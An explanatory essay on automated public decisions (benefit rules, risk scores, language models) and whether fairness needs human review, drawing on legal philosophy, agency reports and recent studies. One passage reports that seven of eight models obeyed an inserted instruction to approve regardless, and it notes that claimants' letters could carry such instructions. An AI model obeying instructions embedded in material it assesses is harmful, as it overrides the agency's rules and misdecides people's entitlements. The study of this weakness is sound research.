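# Automated Public Decisions Without Human Review of Fairness

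## Automated decisions, human review and what "safely" would mean

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials used to make, such as who receives a benefit, how much care the state will fund, who pays a penalty and who counts as a risk. Much of it involves no artificial intelligence. Scotland pays some child benefits this way, New Zealand renews unemployment benefits, and South Africa introduced a digital programme in 2020 to determine who qualifies for its Social Relief of Distress grant. South Africa's High Court later found the grant's automated vetting unconstitutional, as allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) reports, and the government has appealed.

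An automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without any official having considered the case. The dispute is over whether governments can safely make such decisions when nobody can check that the result is fair to that person.

### One claim, from form to letter

Joan Pell cleans offices and earns £700 every four weeks. She applies online for a rent supplement, open to tenants who earn less than £1,000 a month, and types in her rent, her address and her employer's name. The form has no box for how often her wages arrive, but an adviser could already ask her at this point.

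The software then pulls her earnings from the tax authority's records. A clerk could look over doubtful matches, but hers is sound: £700 on 2 May and £700 on 30 May. Next comes the rule. May adds up to £1,400, which is over the limit, so the result is a refusal. (Joan has thirteen paydays a year, so one month usually holds two of them. Her average is about £758 a month.)

An official who opened the file now could spot the two paydays and, if the law allowed it, replace the refusal with an award, which is called an override. Discretion is the power to choose between outcomes or to weigh circumstances that the rules do not list. But nobody opens the file, and the letter goes out overnight with the total, the limit and a phone number. Joan can challenge the refusal, and a person would then read her account. Months later, an analyst comparing refusals could find that people on four-weekly wages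 fail the test about once a year for reasons unrelated to how much they earn.

Real agencies differ in which of these points they staff. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, a computer awards the Scottish Child Payment if the claimant meets the criteria and passes every other claim to a case worker. Under that design, the computer could not have refused Joan's claim. Similarly, New Zealand's software can renew Jobseeker Support but never declines anyone. Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications* lists the conditions for an automatic renewal: the person has recently confirmed their circumstances, has reapplied on time, reports no changes, has no partner, and has attended a work seminar or talked to staff about work. Staff handle everyone else.

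Some automated systems elsewhere do issue adverse decisions. A contributor to the British welfare-rights forum thread *A.I. making decisions on benefit claims?* described a Winter Fuel Payment letter that was wrong about who else in the household qualified. Its second page included the notice "This decision is based solely on automated processing", and the recipient was responsible for reporting the mistake.

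### Rules, scores and language models

Joan's claim ran on fixed rules in code. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* describes a rules-based decision as one that applies clear, set criteria to the information the agency holds, with no discretion required. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with the code can trace why. But the code can fail to match the law. In Australia, a 2022 law change gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. Nobody coded that step, and the system wrongly cancelled payments for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

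A statistical risk score estimates how likely an event is, based on past cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a simple one that Kentucky's courts used between 2011 and 2013 for defendants awaiting trial. It had twelve yes-or-no questions with points attached, and judges saw only the risk band, not the total. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and a past failure to appear in court added 2 each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band. One more point, for lacking a verified means of support, made the same person "high risk".

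Such a score describes people who gave the same answers. It has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it, as Kentucky's legislature did in June 2011 when it recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands. Modern versions replace the points table with a machine-learning model, which nobody can read the way they could read the table. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing one that picks Universal Credit claims for staff to review and decide, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department keeps some of the criteria confidential.

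Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text in response to written instructions. They can take in material that a rule or a points table cannot, such as a letter or a case history. One stark example concerns grants rather than benefits. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency fed descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT in 2025 and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. For a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy, the chatbot's whole analysis was "#DEI". The department adopted the outputs wholesale to end more than 1,400 grants, and in May 2026 a federal court held the terminations unconstitutional. These decisions are harder for a reviewer to check than Joan's refusal, because the criterion was a vague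 phrase in a prompt and the reason a model prints may not be what produced its answer.

### Where people come in

People can be involved in this process in three ways. In human review, an official examines the case and can change the result before the decision takes effect. In an appeal, the affected person challenges the decision afterwards, either by asking the same agency to reconsider or by going to a tribunal. In monitoring, staff or auditors track the total numbers of refusals and mistakes, and how these are distributed across groups.

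Each role catches different things. A reviewer could have spared Joan the refusal. An appeal helps her only if she makes one, and it doesn't protect the next cleaner who is paid every four weeks from the same refusal. Monitoring could expose the flaw for everyone affected, but only if somebody records how often people are paid.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development requires two of the three safeguards. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires that people hear any appeal, with the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the automated part of it. It also requires regular monitoring in proportion to the risk, but not review before a decision takes effect. If monitoring reveals a problem, the ministry must fix it or bring back "substantial human involvement", at which point the decision no longer counts as automated.

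The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) puts more weight on human oversight before a decision takes effect, when a person can still prevent the harm. But the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mainly lists reasons why the person reviewing a decision at that point may change nothing. Reviewers may lack time, information or authority, or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lawyers use the test of meaningful human involvement to distinguish a person who took part in a decision from one who only confirmed the machine's result. Some schemes do not let people override the result. In Australian aged care, for example, assessors enter the data but cannot change the outcome.

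Software can also check officials' decisions. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to review food-assistance cases before benefits are paid. An official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found more than $150,000 in potential errors across about 1,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the tool works and does not hold back payments that staff had properly approved.

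### Fair to whom, and in what sense

Individual fairness means treating a person according to the relevant facts of their case. Group fairness means there are no unjustified differences in outcomes or errors between groups, such as ethnic groups. A procedure is fair if the person learns what is at issue and why, can put forward their facts, and gets an answer from someone with no stake in the result.

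Joan's refusal passes one of these and fails another. If four-weekly wages are equally common among men and women and across ethnic groups, the calendar-month rule refuses the same share of each group and passes a test of group fairness. But it still treats Joan, who earns £758 a month, as if she earned £1,400. The procedure is tolerably fair, since she gets a reason and a way to challenge the decision, though only after the refusal.

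Computer scientists use "individual fairness" in a narrower sense, which causes confusion. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, explains that they mean people who are similar for the purposes of the task get similar outcomes. Joan's refusal could pass that test, since everyone with £1,400 in May got the same letter. Binns distinguishes this from "individual justice", the older idea that each person deserves case-by-case assessment, which is much closer to the plain meaning given above. The Ministry of Social Development defines bias as unfair and unjustified outcomes for a group, so a bias check would miss Joan's problem. That problem would have to be caught under the separate duty to make sure that automation does not deny people their correct entitlement.

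### What makes a decision consequential

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions for departments, worth up to 169 points, and sorts each project into one of four levels. The questions cover rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, along with how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. An older wording from the Secretariat described decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

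The score measures more than what the person stands to lose. Only 52 of the 169 points come from the questions on impact, while 55 come from the questions on data. A department with strong enough safeguards also deducts 15% from its total. The deduction would lower a project with 90 points (53%) to 76.5 (45%), changing its rating from high impact to moderate, although the claimant stands to lose just as much.

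Scope matters as much as scale. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself, not just preparation for one. That bears on Britain's Universal Credit trial, where the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. But the guide excludes software that only applies straightforward criteria set in law. If the regulation itself set the £1,000 limit and the calendar month, Joan's refusal might fall outside Canada's safeguards even though it left her short of the rent.

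### Four tests of "safely"

To be safe in any reasonable sense, a system has to do well on four counts: how often its decisions are wrong, whom the errors affect, whether anyone notices them, and whether the harm can be undone. A recent New Zealand case shows why all four are needed. In 2026 the country began annual checks on about 330,000 benefit clients and suspended payments to those who did not respond in time. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that 16,270 pensioners and veterans wrongly lost a winter heating supplement. A processing backlog also led to suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 on supplementary assistance. The review blamed a gap in the legislation and an underestimate of the staff workload.

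An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong when someone re-examines them on the full facts. The figure means little unless readers know who re-examined the decisions, which ones they included and what they counted as wrong. Here the ministry's own staff went through 51,000 files by hand to count the backlog cases. The heating suspensions are harder to assess because they followed the law as Parliament had passed it, so an audit of the software against the statute would have marked all 16,270 as correct. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* notes that people who queried the suspensions kept hearing that the system was working as intended under the legislation.

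Averages also don't show who is harmed by mistakes. The heating errors affected only pensioners and veterans. It also matters whether a mistake is a wrongful refusal, which costs the claimant money, or a wrongful award, which costs the treasury. A design like Scotland's automates only favourable results, so the losses from the software's own mistakes fall mostly on the treasury. But under a new US law, states with food-assistance error rates above 6% must cover part of the programme's cost, and a lawyer for the civil liberties group told Michigan Public that this creates an incentive to deny benefits in error.

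Errors in automated decisions can take months to reach senior leaders. A ministry employee asked about the heating payments on 30 April, two days after they began. Senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August, because staff had handled each query as one client's concern, according to Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. Such delays are to be expected, partly because harsh mistakes are hard to detect. McKay points out that a lenient mistake becomes apparent when a released defendant fails to appear or a borrower defaults, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have appeared.

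The ministry restored the payments and paid arrears, which averaged NZ$390 for main benefits. It paid no compensation because the law does not authorise any. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due and cost the client nothing. Others left clients missing income for weeks, and later arrears could not undo a missed bill payment. Outside the benefits system, there may be no equivalent of arrears. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay his bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial, time that could not have been given back if the decision had been a mistake.

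### The four positions

People who accept all four tests still disagree about what would satisfy them.

- Fairness needs a person who knows the context, because rules and past data never list everything that matters in a case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.
- Case-by-case human review does more harm than good, because officials are slow, inconsistent and biased in ways of their own. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai supply the comparison behind this view in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), where they urge agencies to measure software against existing human processes and not against perfection.
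- People are owed a human hearing whatever the error rate. Someone about to lose income or care should be able to put their case to a person who can understand and answer it, and greater accuracy does not pay off that debt.
- Governments should oversee the system instead of each decision, through testing, audit and the power to switch it off. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) contends that the usual policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and it would shift the burden to institutions.

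## Whether fairness needs context that a system does not have

A bill that New Zealand's government introduced in May 2026 would let software make any decision about benefits, according to its opponents in the Green Party (2026). A computer, the party objected, cannot see "whether the rules even fit the situation in front of it". The objection rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Any general rule gives a bad result in some cases that its authors did not foresee.
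2. In those cases, what would be fair depends on facts that nobody recorded.
3. Software works only from recorded facts.
4. So software cannot tell when its own result is unfair.

A system's lack of context is a reason for human review only if an official would look beyond the record and make good use of what they found.

Suppose Colin Marsh claims an unemployment benefit and has an appointment at the job centre every second Tuesday. Anyone who misses an appointment without ringing beforehand loses four weeks' benefit. On Monday night his appendix bursts and an ambulance takes him to hospital. By Tuesday evening his record has two new entries, "did not attend" and "no contact", and the software stops his benefit. Both entries are true and the software has applied the rule correctly, but almost anyone would call the result unfair.

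### Why general rules misfire

Aristotle described this kind of failure in the fourth century BC, in *Of equity*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. People praise both justice and equity, the quality of someone who does not insist on the letter of the law, but if the two differ, it seems that one of them cannot be good. Aristotle answers that equity is a kind of justice, which corrects the law where it fails because it is general. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so they lay down what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. He blames neither the law nor the lawmaker, because human conduct is too varied for any general statement to fit all of it. He says that whoever meets an exception should decide as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compares this to a lead ruler that masons used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

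Colin's case is easy by that test, because the people who wrote the rule are very unlikely to have wanted to fine a man for being in surgery.

In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that rules have an "open texture", which means that their general words have clear instances and uncertain edges. A rule against vehicles in a park covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Further rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt, because they use general words too. Hart argues that better wording would not be enough either, because rule-makers do not know every combination of facts that will come up and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who made the park rule chose quiet over cars. They never thought about a child's electric toy car, so they did not settle whether quiet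 should also outweigh the child's fun, and someone has to choose when that case comes up.

Aristotle and Hart disagree about how a decision-maker resolves an exception. Aristotle thinks the lawmaker would know the answer if asked, while Hart thinks the lawmaker might have to create one. Software that predicted lawmakers' wishes well could, in principle, apply equity if an answer already exists. But when there is no existing answer, deciding the case is a small act of lawmaking, and making the software more accurate would not establish who should have the authority to do that.

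Hart also limited the scope of step 1. He complained that legal theorists tend either to ignore the uncertainty in rules or to exaggerate it. Fixed rules work well where one fact outweighs almost all other circumstances, as with killing, which has only a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. They also work where people mainly need some clear rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. Where the relevant circumstances vary too much, lawmakers use a standard such as "reasonable care" and leave those circumstances to be weighed later. The argument from context therefore has far more force against automating sanctions for missed appointments, which are closer to the reasonable care case, than against automating a pension that starts at a set age, which is close to the road rule.

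Hart's opponent Lon Fuller insisted in their 1958 debate that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. If he was right, software can't safely decide the cases where the wording is clear and send only the uncertain ones to staff. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Colin's case resembles the truck more than the roller skates. He plainly missed his appointment, so a filter that looked for doubtful wording would have let the sanction through.

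### A missing field, a missing exception or a missing judgement

The explanation in step 2, that the unfairness comes from facts nobody recorded, is only sometimes true. Small changes to Colin's story change where the fault lies and how to fix it.

If the rule already excuses anyone who was in hospital, the law is fine and the software only lacks a fact. The agency can get that fact by texting people to ask about hospital stays before any sanction, or by linking its records to hospital admissions, with some loss of privacy. This requires no discretion, because an official who had the fact would apply the same rule and reach the same result as the software.

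Now suppose Colin's sister rang on Wednesday and a clerk typed "in hospital" into his file, but the rule excuses only people who ring beforehand. More data would not change the outcome, and a sympathetic official with no discretion could not lawfully change it either. Until someone with the power to change the rule adds an exception, everyone in Colin's position loses the money. New Zealand's wrongly suspended heating payments were largely a failure of this type, since the review traced them to a gap in the legislation.

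Finally, suppose that the rule excuses anyone with a "good reason", and that the patient was Colin's neighbour. He sat with her until five in the morning, slept through his alarm and rang the job centre at four in the afternoon. The agency has every fact on file and the rule needs no correction, but someone still has to judge whether his reason is good enough. That person needs discretion, enough time to use it and an obligation to explain the result.

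The first two repairs together are the best answer to steps 1 and 2, because an agency can keep a given misfire from recurring once it has seen it. After the first case like Colin's, it can add a question about hospital stays and an exception for them. Software then applies the change to every claimant in the country, whereas a lenient official helps only the people in one queue.

But an exception is also a general rule, and its wording will leave some cases unsettled too. For example, "in hospital" might or might not cover an outpatient scan, a night in the waiting room, or a parent at a child's bedside. Each new field on the form also gives claimants another question to misread. And somebody has to notice the first case like Colin's, which is far from certain when each complaint reaches staff as one client's concern.

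Adding more rules can even backfire with human staff. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, describes welfare regulations so long and so often amended that nobody could follow more than the basic ones. Workers enforced the rest selectively, so rules meant to limit their discretion increased it. Software handles large numbers of rules better than people do, but it handles contradictory rules no better unless someone has told it which one prevails.

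### What officials do with what they know

An official would see the same two entries for Colin that the software processed, so the case for human review depends on what the official does after reading them.

Lipsky thought discretion was very hard to remove from this kind of work. He argued that some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and that others call for sensitive observation because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. He also argued that discretion makes clients believe the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate in their eyes. Discretion can have this effect without improving the decisions.

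The same book is strong evidence against idealising officials. Lipsky wrote that large caseloads force front-line workers to deal with people in bulk, although in principle they respond to the individual. At best they do this in ways that are more or less fair, and at worst they fall back on favouritism, stereotypes and routine. An official with ten minutes for Colin's file and forty more waiting may well stop his money too.

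Human decision-makers have far more context than an automated system, but they seem to use little of it. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees that use a small number of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This weakens but does not refute the premise that people use rich context. A decision tree could match a judge in 95 cases out of 100 and miss the five in which the judge noticed something odd, which are the cases where context is supposed to matter. The paper itself gives a reason to keep an override for cases in which the data contain errors or the facts are unusual.

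When officials do use what they know, the results depend on their motives. Lipsky describes American veterans' hospitals that could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors put patients who needed treatment but not a bed on the pre-admission list, pretending they would soon be admitted. Once the rules allowed outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 people moved directly from it to the new programme. The doctors had been practising something close to equity by applying the pre-admission category loosely so that patients could get the care they needed.

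Staff at the Boston Housing Authority stretched categories too. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the authority told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked sending people where they did not want to live, and worried most about the elderly, poor white tenants whom they had traditionally favoured. They read the provisions for exceptions very liberally for those applicants and coached them on how to count as emergencies, while other people's files went missing, and the plan failed. A written power to make exceptions looks the same in both cases, and it would seldom be clear from the file which kind of official had used it.

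The computer scientist Reuben Binns has given the argument for human officials its modern form. He traces the idea of individual justice to Aristotle's remark that some things cannot be settled rightly in general terms, and notes that German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. He argues that a statistical model cannot provide it, even if the model treats similar people alike, because it gives the same result to everyone who shares the same recorded features. A human reviewer may be able to provide it by considering information the algorithm leaves out and reasoning about mitigating circumstances in ways the algorithm could not.

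If individual justice forbids any generalisation from earlier cases, then experienced officials routinely violate it too. The official who excuses Colin because she has seen what a burst appendix does to people is also generalising. A weaker version of the argument avoids this objection. A person can decide which facts matter after seeing the case, while the designers of a scoring model choose its inputs in advance.

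In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns himself warns that applying human judgement to some cases and not to others creates a new inequity. For example, an agency might have staff review only the sanctions that claimants dispute in writing. Claimants who write good letters would then get individual justice, while those who can barely write would still be subject to the rule. The announcement of a seminar by Binns (2020), *Human judgements in AI loops*, suggests that the usual division of labour, in which algorithms handle the patterns and people handle the problematic cases, may raise more ethical questions than it resolves.

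Someone has to find the problematic cases, and if step 4 is right, software cannot do it. The argument from context therefore undermines the compromise that people most often draw from it, in which software chooses which cases staff see. The argument instead supports human review of every harsh decision, or some way for claimants to bring their own cases forward.

### Software that can read a letter

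Step 3 was accurate for older systems, since a benefits rule written in code takes in dates and amounts and ignores everything else. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in a law journal in 2022, could still describe algorithms in general as following predetermined rules and unable to adapt to new circumstances. Language models are the strongest counterexample. If Colin writes "I was in hospital from Monday night", a model can take this into account even though no form has a box for it. It is still unclear whether a model responds to the right parts of a letter.

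Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on rule-bound decisions in health care, finance and education, using 162 prompts based on nine scenarios. In one scenario, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage with a credit score of 672, but the rule requires 680. One version added a vivid story about housing insecurity and personal danger. Another added a passage of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. A third raised the score to 700, which changed the right answer from refusal to approval.

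The hardship stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins measured the effect as 0.003 using Cohen's h, which is 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂ for two rates p₁ and p₂. An effect of that size would change an approval rate of 50% by about 0.15 of a percentage point. For people, they cite values between 0.3 and 0.8, and 0.3 would raise the rate from 50% to about 65%. The human figures come from earlier research on other tasks, such as jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, so the comparison is loose. But they are at least 100 times as large, so even a large error in the comparison would still leave a difference. Removing the instruction to ignore the stories did not change the result.

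The models did less well when the evidence changed, with decisions responding as they should have in 82.2% of those checks. When the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight models followed it. This is a concern for any agency that plans to give claimants' letters to a model, because a letter can also contain instructions.

The main result counts partly against the argument from context and partly for it. Chun and Elkins decided in advance that hardship was irrelevant, because the rule mentioned only the score. On that assumption, the models did better than people do. But in Aristotle's exceptional case, the rule's list of relevant facts is itself wrong. A model that applies the rule despite a moving story will also apply it despite Colin's, if the rule has no exception for hospital. Chun and Elkins did not try to show whether models should respond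 to such stories, and they point out that real accounts of hardship may contain evidence relevant to the decision. In an additional test with five scenarios from immigration, where the law provides for exceptions, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 of a percentage point.

Models are less consistent where the law leaves room for argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which each model judged hard legal questions from real cases. Every model's results shifted with changes that should have made no legal difference, including the order of the parties and of their arguments. The larger models were sometimes hard to persuade, apparently because they had formed a view of the question, while some smaller ones were because they struggled to evaluate the competing arguments. The paper identifies senior lawyers and judges as the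 proper comparison but leaves that test for later work, so these results don't show whether a human judge would be more consistent.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared models with people and found mixed results. The models showed less of the halo effect, in which one attractive trait influences how a person's other traits are judged. They showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think someone a better person because they have been wronged. Results also varied between models and from run to run. A claimant whose letter describes mistreatment by an employer might therefore get a better decision from a model than another claimant with the same entitlement, which the law does not intend.

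An agency might try to make a model's decisions more consistent by showing it how staff decided similar cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) suggests that this can distort the decisions in other ways. The researchers gave models a request along with several past cases, then changed the recorded outcomes of those cases separately from their facts. In one example, after they relabelled the past cases as approvals, the model approved the request six times out of six and gave "similar past cases" as a reason. But when the past cases had facts that justified approval and no outcomes were shown, models on average approved the new request less often, perhaps because it looked weaker by comparison. The effect of the recorded outcomes shrank to about a fifth of its size when the past cases were variants of a different request, so it is strongest when the past cases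 look most relevant. If an agency had wrongly sanctioned a hundred people in hospital, showing a model those cases would push it towards sanctioning Colin.

### Finding out what nobody supplied

In all of these experiments, the model assessed the contents of a file it was given. Colin's original file contained nothing about a hospital. To treat him fairly, a decision-maker would have to notice that two entries were too little information to base a decision on.

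Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them access to its training materials for staff who decide unemployment claims. They used these materials to write three types of cases: clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, and undecidable without more information. In one example, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, the going rate is $32 to $38, and the worker quits within a week. Under the department's guide, staff should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, but the case doesn't include that information.

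Four leading AI platforms received the same relevant statutes, regulations and guidance, but on cases with too little information to determine eligibility, they were right only 15% of the time on average. They usually erred by declaring the person eligible or ineligible when the correct answer was that more information was needed. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision, made the models withhold decisions on clear cases as well.

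What worked was a checklist. Afane and colleagues' method first extracts the known facts F from the case, then extracts from the law and the guide the list of requirements R that a decision has to meet. It compares the two to find the gap:

G = {r ∈ R : the facts in F do not settle r}

The software decides only if G is empty. Otherwise it reports the case as inconclusive and lists what is missing. With this method, accuracy across all three types of case rose to 89%, measured against the answers the researchers had built into the cases. The 15% figure is therefore largely due to how people had set the models up and should not be taken as the limit of what they can do.

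Asking the right question may be harder than seeing that one is needed. Afane and colleagues review earlier tests of this. In one, models chose the correct clarifying question for an incomplete logic or maths problem only 40–50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete version. In another, models diagnosed medical cases 11% less accurately when prompted to ask questions than when they answered immediately. Newer models may well do better, but an agency would need to test a model's ability to ask the right question separately from its ability to read a file.

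The checklist method can fill in missing facts, but it also has a limit that Aristotle would have recognised, which is that it cannot supply a missing exception. The requirements in R come from the law and the agency's own guide. If the guide lists illness as an excuse, the software finds a gap in Colin's file and requests the missing information. If nobody thought to list illness, R has no such entry, G is empty and his money stops.

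An official with the same guide has one advantage here, being free to ask Colin what happened without knowing what kind of answer to expect. But an agency could also have its software ask every claimant that question before any sanction, and a language model could read the replies. Colin could answer in one sentence. The software could then cancel the sanction by itself if the rule excused people in hospital. Without such an exception, his answer would help him only if someone had the power to depart from the rule. The models that Chun and Elkins tested barely changed their approvals when applicants described hardship, which suggests that his answer would otherwise make little difference.

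## Why statistical measures of group fairness do not settle what is fair

Even if no official looks at a claim like Joan's or Colin's, monitoring can reveal gaps between groups in refusals or mistakes. Computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure these gaps. If one of these measures captured what is fair between groups, a system that passed it could run without anyone reviewing its decisions for discrimination. But the measures conflict, so a system that passes one will often fail another, and European courts have not settled on one.

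### One test and two error rates

Suppose an agency's software looks for overpaid benefit claims. When it flags a claim, the agency stops payment until the claimant sends in documents. Two ethnic groups, X and Y, have 1,000 claimants each. The agency is overpaying 400 people in Group X and 200 in Group Y. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the overpaid claims, and 80% of its flags are correct.

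| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 400 | 200 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Paid correctly | 600 | 800 |
| Paid correctly but flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of correctly paid people flagged | 13.3% | 5% |

The agency could truthfully say that the software finds the same share of overpayments in both groups and that its flags are equally likely to be correct. A lawyer for Group X could truthfully reply that correctly paid people in that group are more than two and a half times as likely to lose their money as those in the other group.

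The gap can arise without any prejudice in the software. One flag in five is wrong in each group, so the group with more overpaid claims also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer correctly paid people.

The agency could close the gap, but each way of doing so has a drawback. It could search less hard in Group X, finding 30% of overpaid claims there and 80% in Group Y. It could stop another 67 correct payments in Group Y, which would put both groups at 13.3% and help nobody. Or it could improve the test for Group X until 91% of flags there were right, but the gap would return if it then made the same improvement for Group Y, whose rate would fall to 1.9%.

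The same arithmetic works for any numbers. Let p be the share of a group that is overpaid, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of overpaid claims that the software misses. In a group of N people, the software makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people whose payments are correct gives the false positive rate:

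FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false-flag rate is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% for Group X and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for Group Y. If two groups differ in prevalence (p) and the flags are equally reliable but imperfect for both, the groups cannot have both the same false-flag rate and the same missed-case rate.

Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants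 reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, equally reliable ratings had to produce some imbalance in the errors. Both sides' numbers were right, but they were using different definitions of fairness.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

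- Calibration: of the people in each group who score 70%, for example, 70% turn out to be true cases.
- Balance for true cases: people who are true cases get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for everyone else: people who are not true cases also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal true rates. Even coming close to all three requires being close to one of those situations.

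Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human decision-makers. Replacing the software with officials would not remove the conflict. But the conflict could matter less if the officials found out facts that the software lacked and so made fewer mistakes. If 98% of flags were right, there would be about 7 wrong flags in Group X and 3 in Group Y, instead of 80 and 40.

The theorem also matters little when a decision requires no prediction. Software that applies an income limit to correct earnings figures can be right every time, and then all three conditions hold. The conflict is a problem for fraud scores and bail scores, which are guesses about facts that nobody yet knows.

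### What each measure takes for granted

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) shows that each measure contains an assumption about what people deserve, so none is simply the right one. Demographic parity requires the software to flag the same share of each group. That makes sense if the recorded differences between groups are false, or result from an injustice that the agency does not want to repeat. Equal error rates make sense only if the records are accurate and the agency accepts the situation they describe. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but it does not determine who should bear the mistakes.

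In the example, the choice depends on where the 40% figure came from. If investigators had spent years checking Group X more closely, they would have found more overpayments there even if overpayments were equally common in both groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes this problem in police records, where extra patrols in an immigrant neighbourhood produce more recorded crime. An error rate calculated from such records would also be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the formula, so someone has to know how the agency collected its data and judge whether to trust it.

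### What a European court would ask

European Union law does not prescribe a fixed measure of fairness, according to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020). It prohibits direct discrimination, in which a decision depends on a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Wachter and colleagues expect most cases about software to involve indirect discrimination. The claimant has to present enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the agency then has to rebut it or justify the rule. The court has to exercise judgement at each step.

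Stopping a payment plainly disadvantages the claimant, but it is less obvious whether examining a claim more closely does too. The Dutch tax administration used nationality in a risk model for childcare benefits, which made staff more likely to examine non-Dutch applicants' claims by hand. Weerts and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority treated this human review as a disadvantage in itself.

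The court also has to define the group. David Parris complained of discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together. His partner could get a survivor's pension only if they had formed a civil partnership before Parris turned 60, but the law did not allow civil partnerships until after that. The EU's Court of Justice held that a rule that does not discriminate on either of two grounds alone cannot discriminate on the two combined. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the Court has still not explicitly recognised discrimination against people at the intersection of two groups, such as black women.

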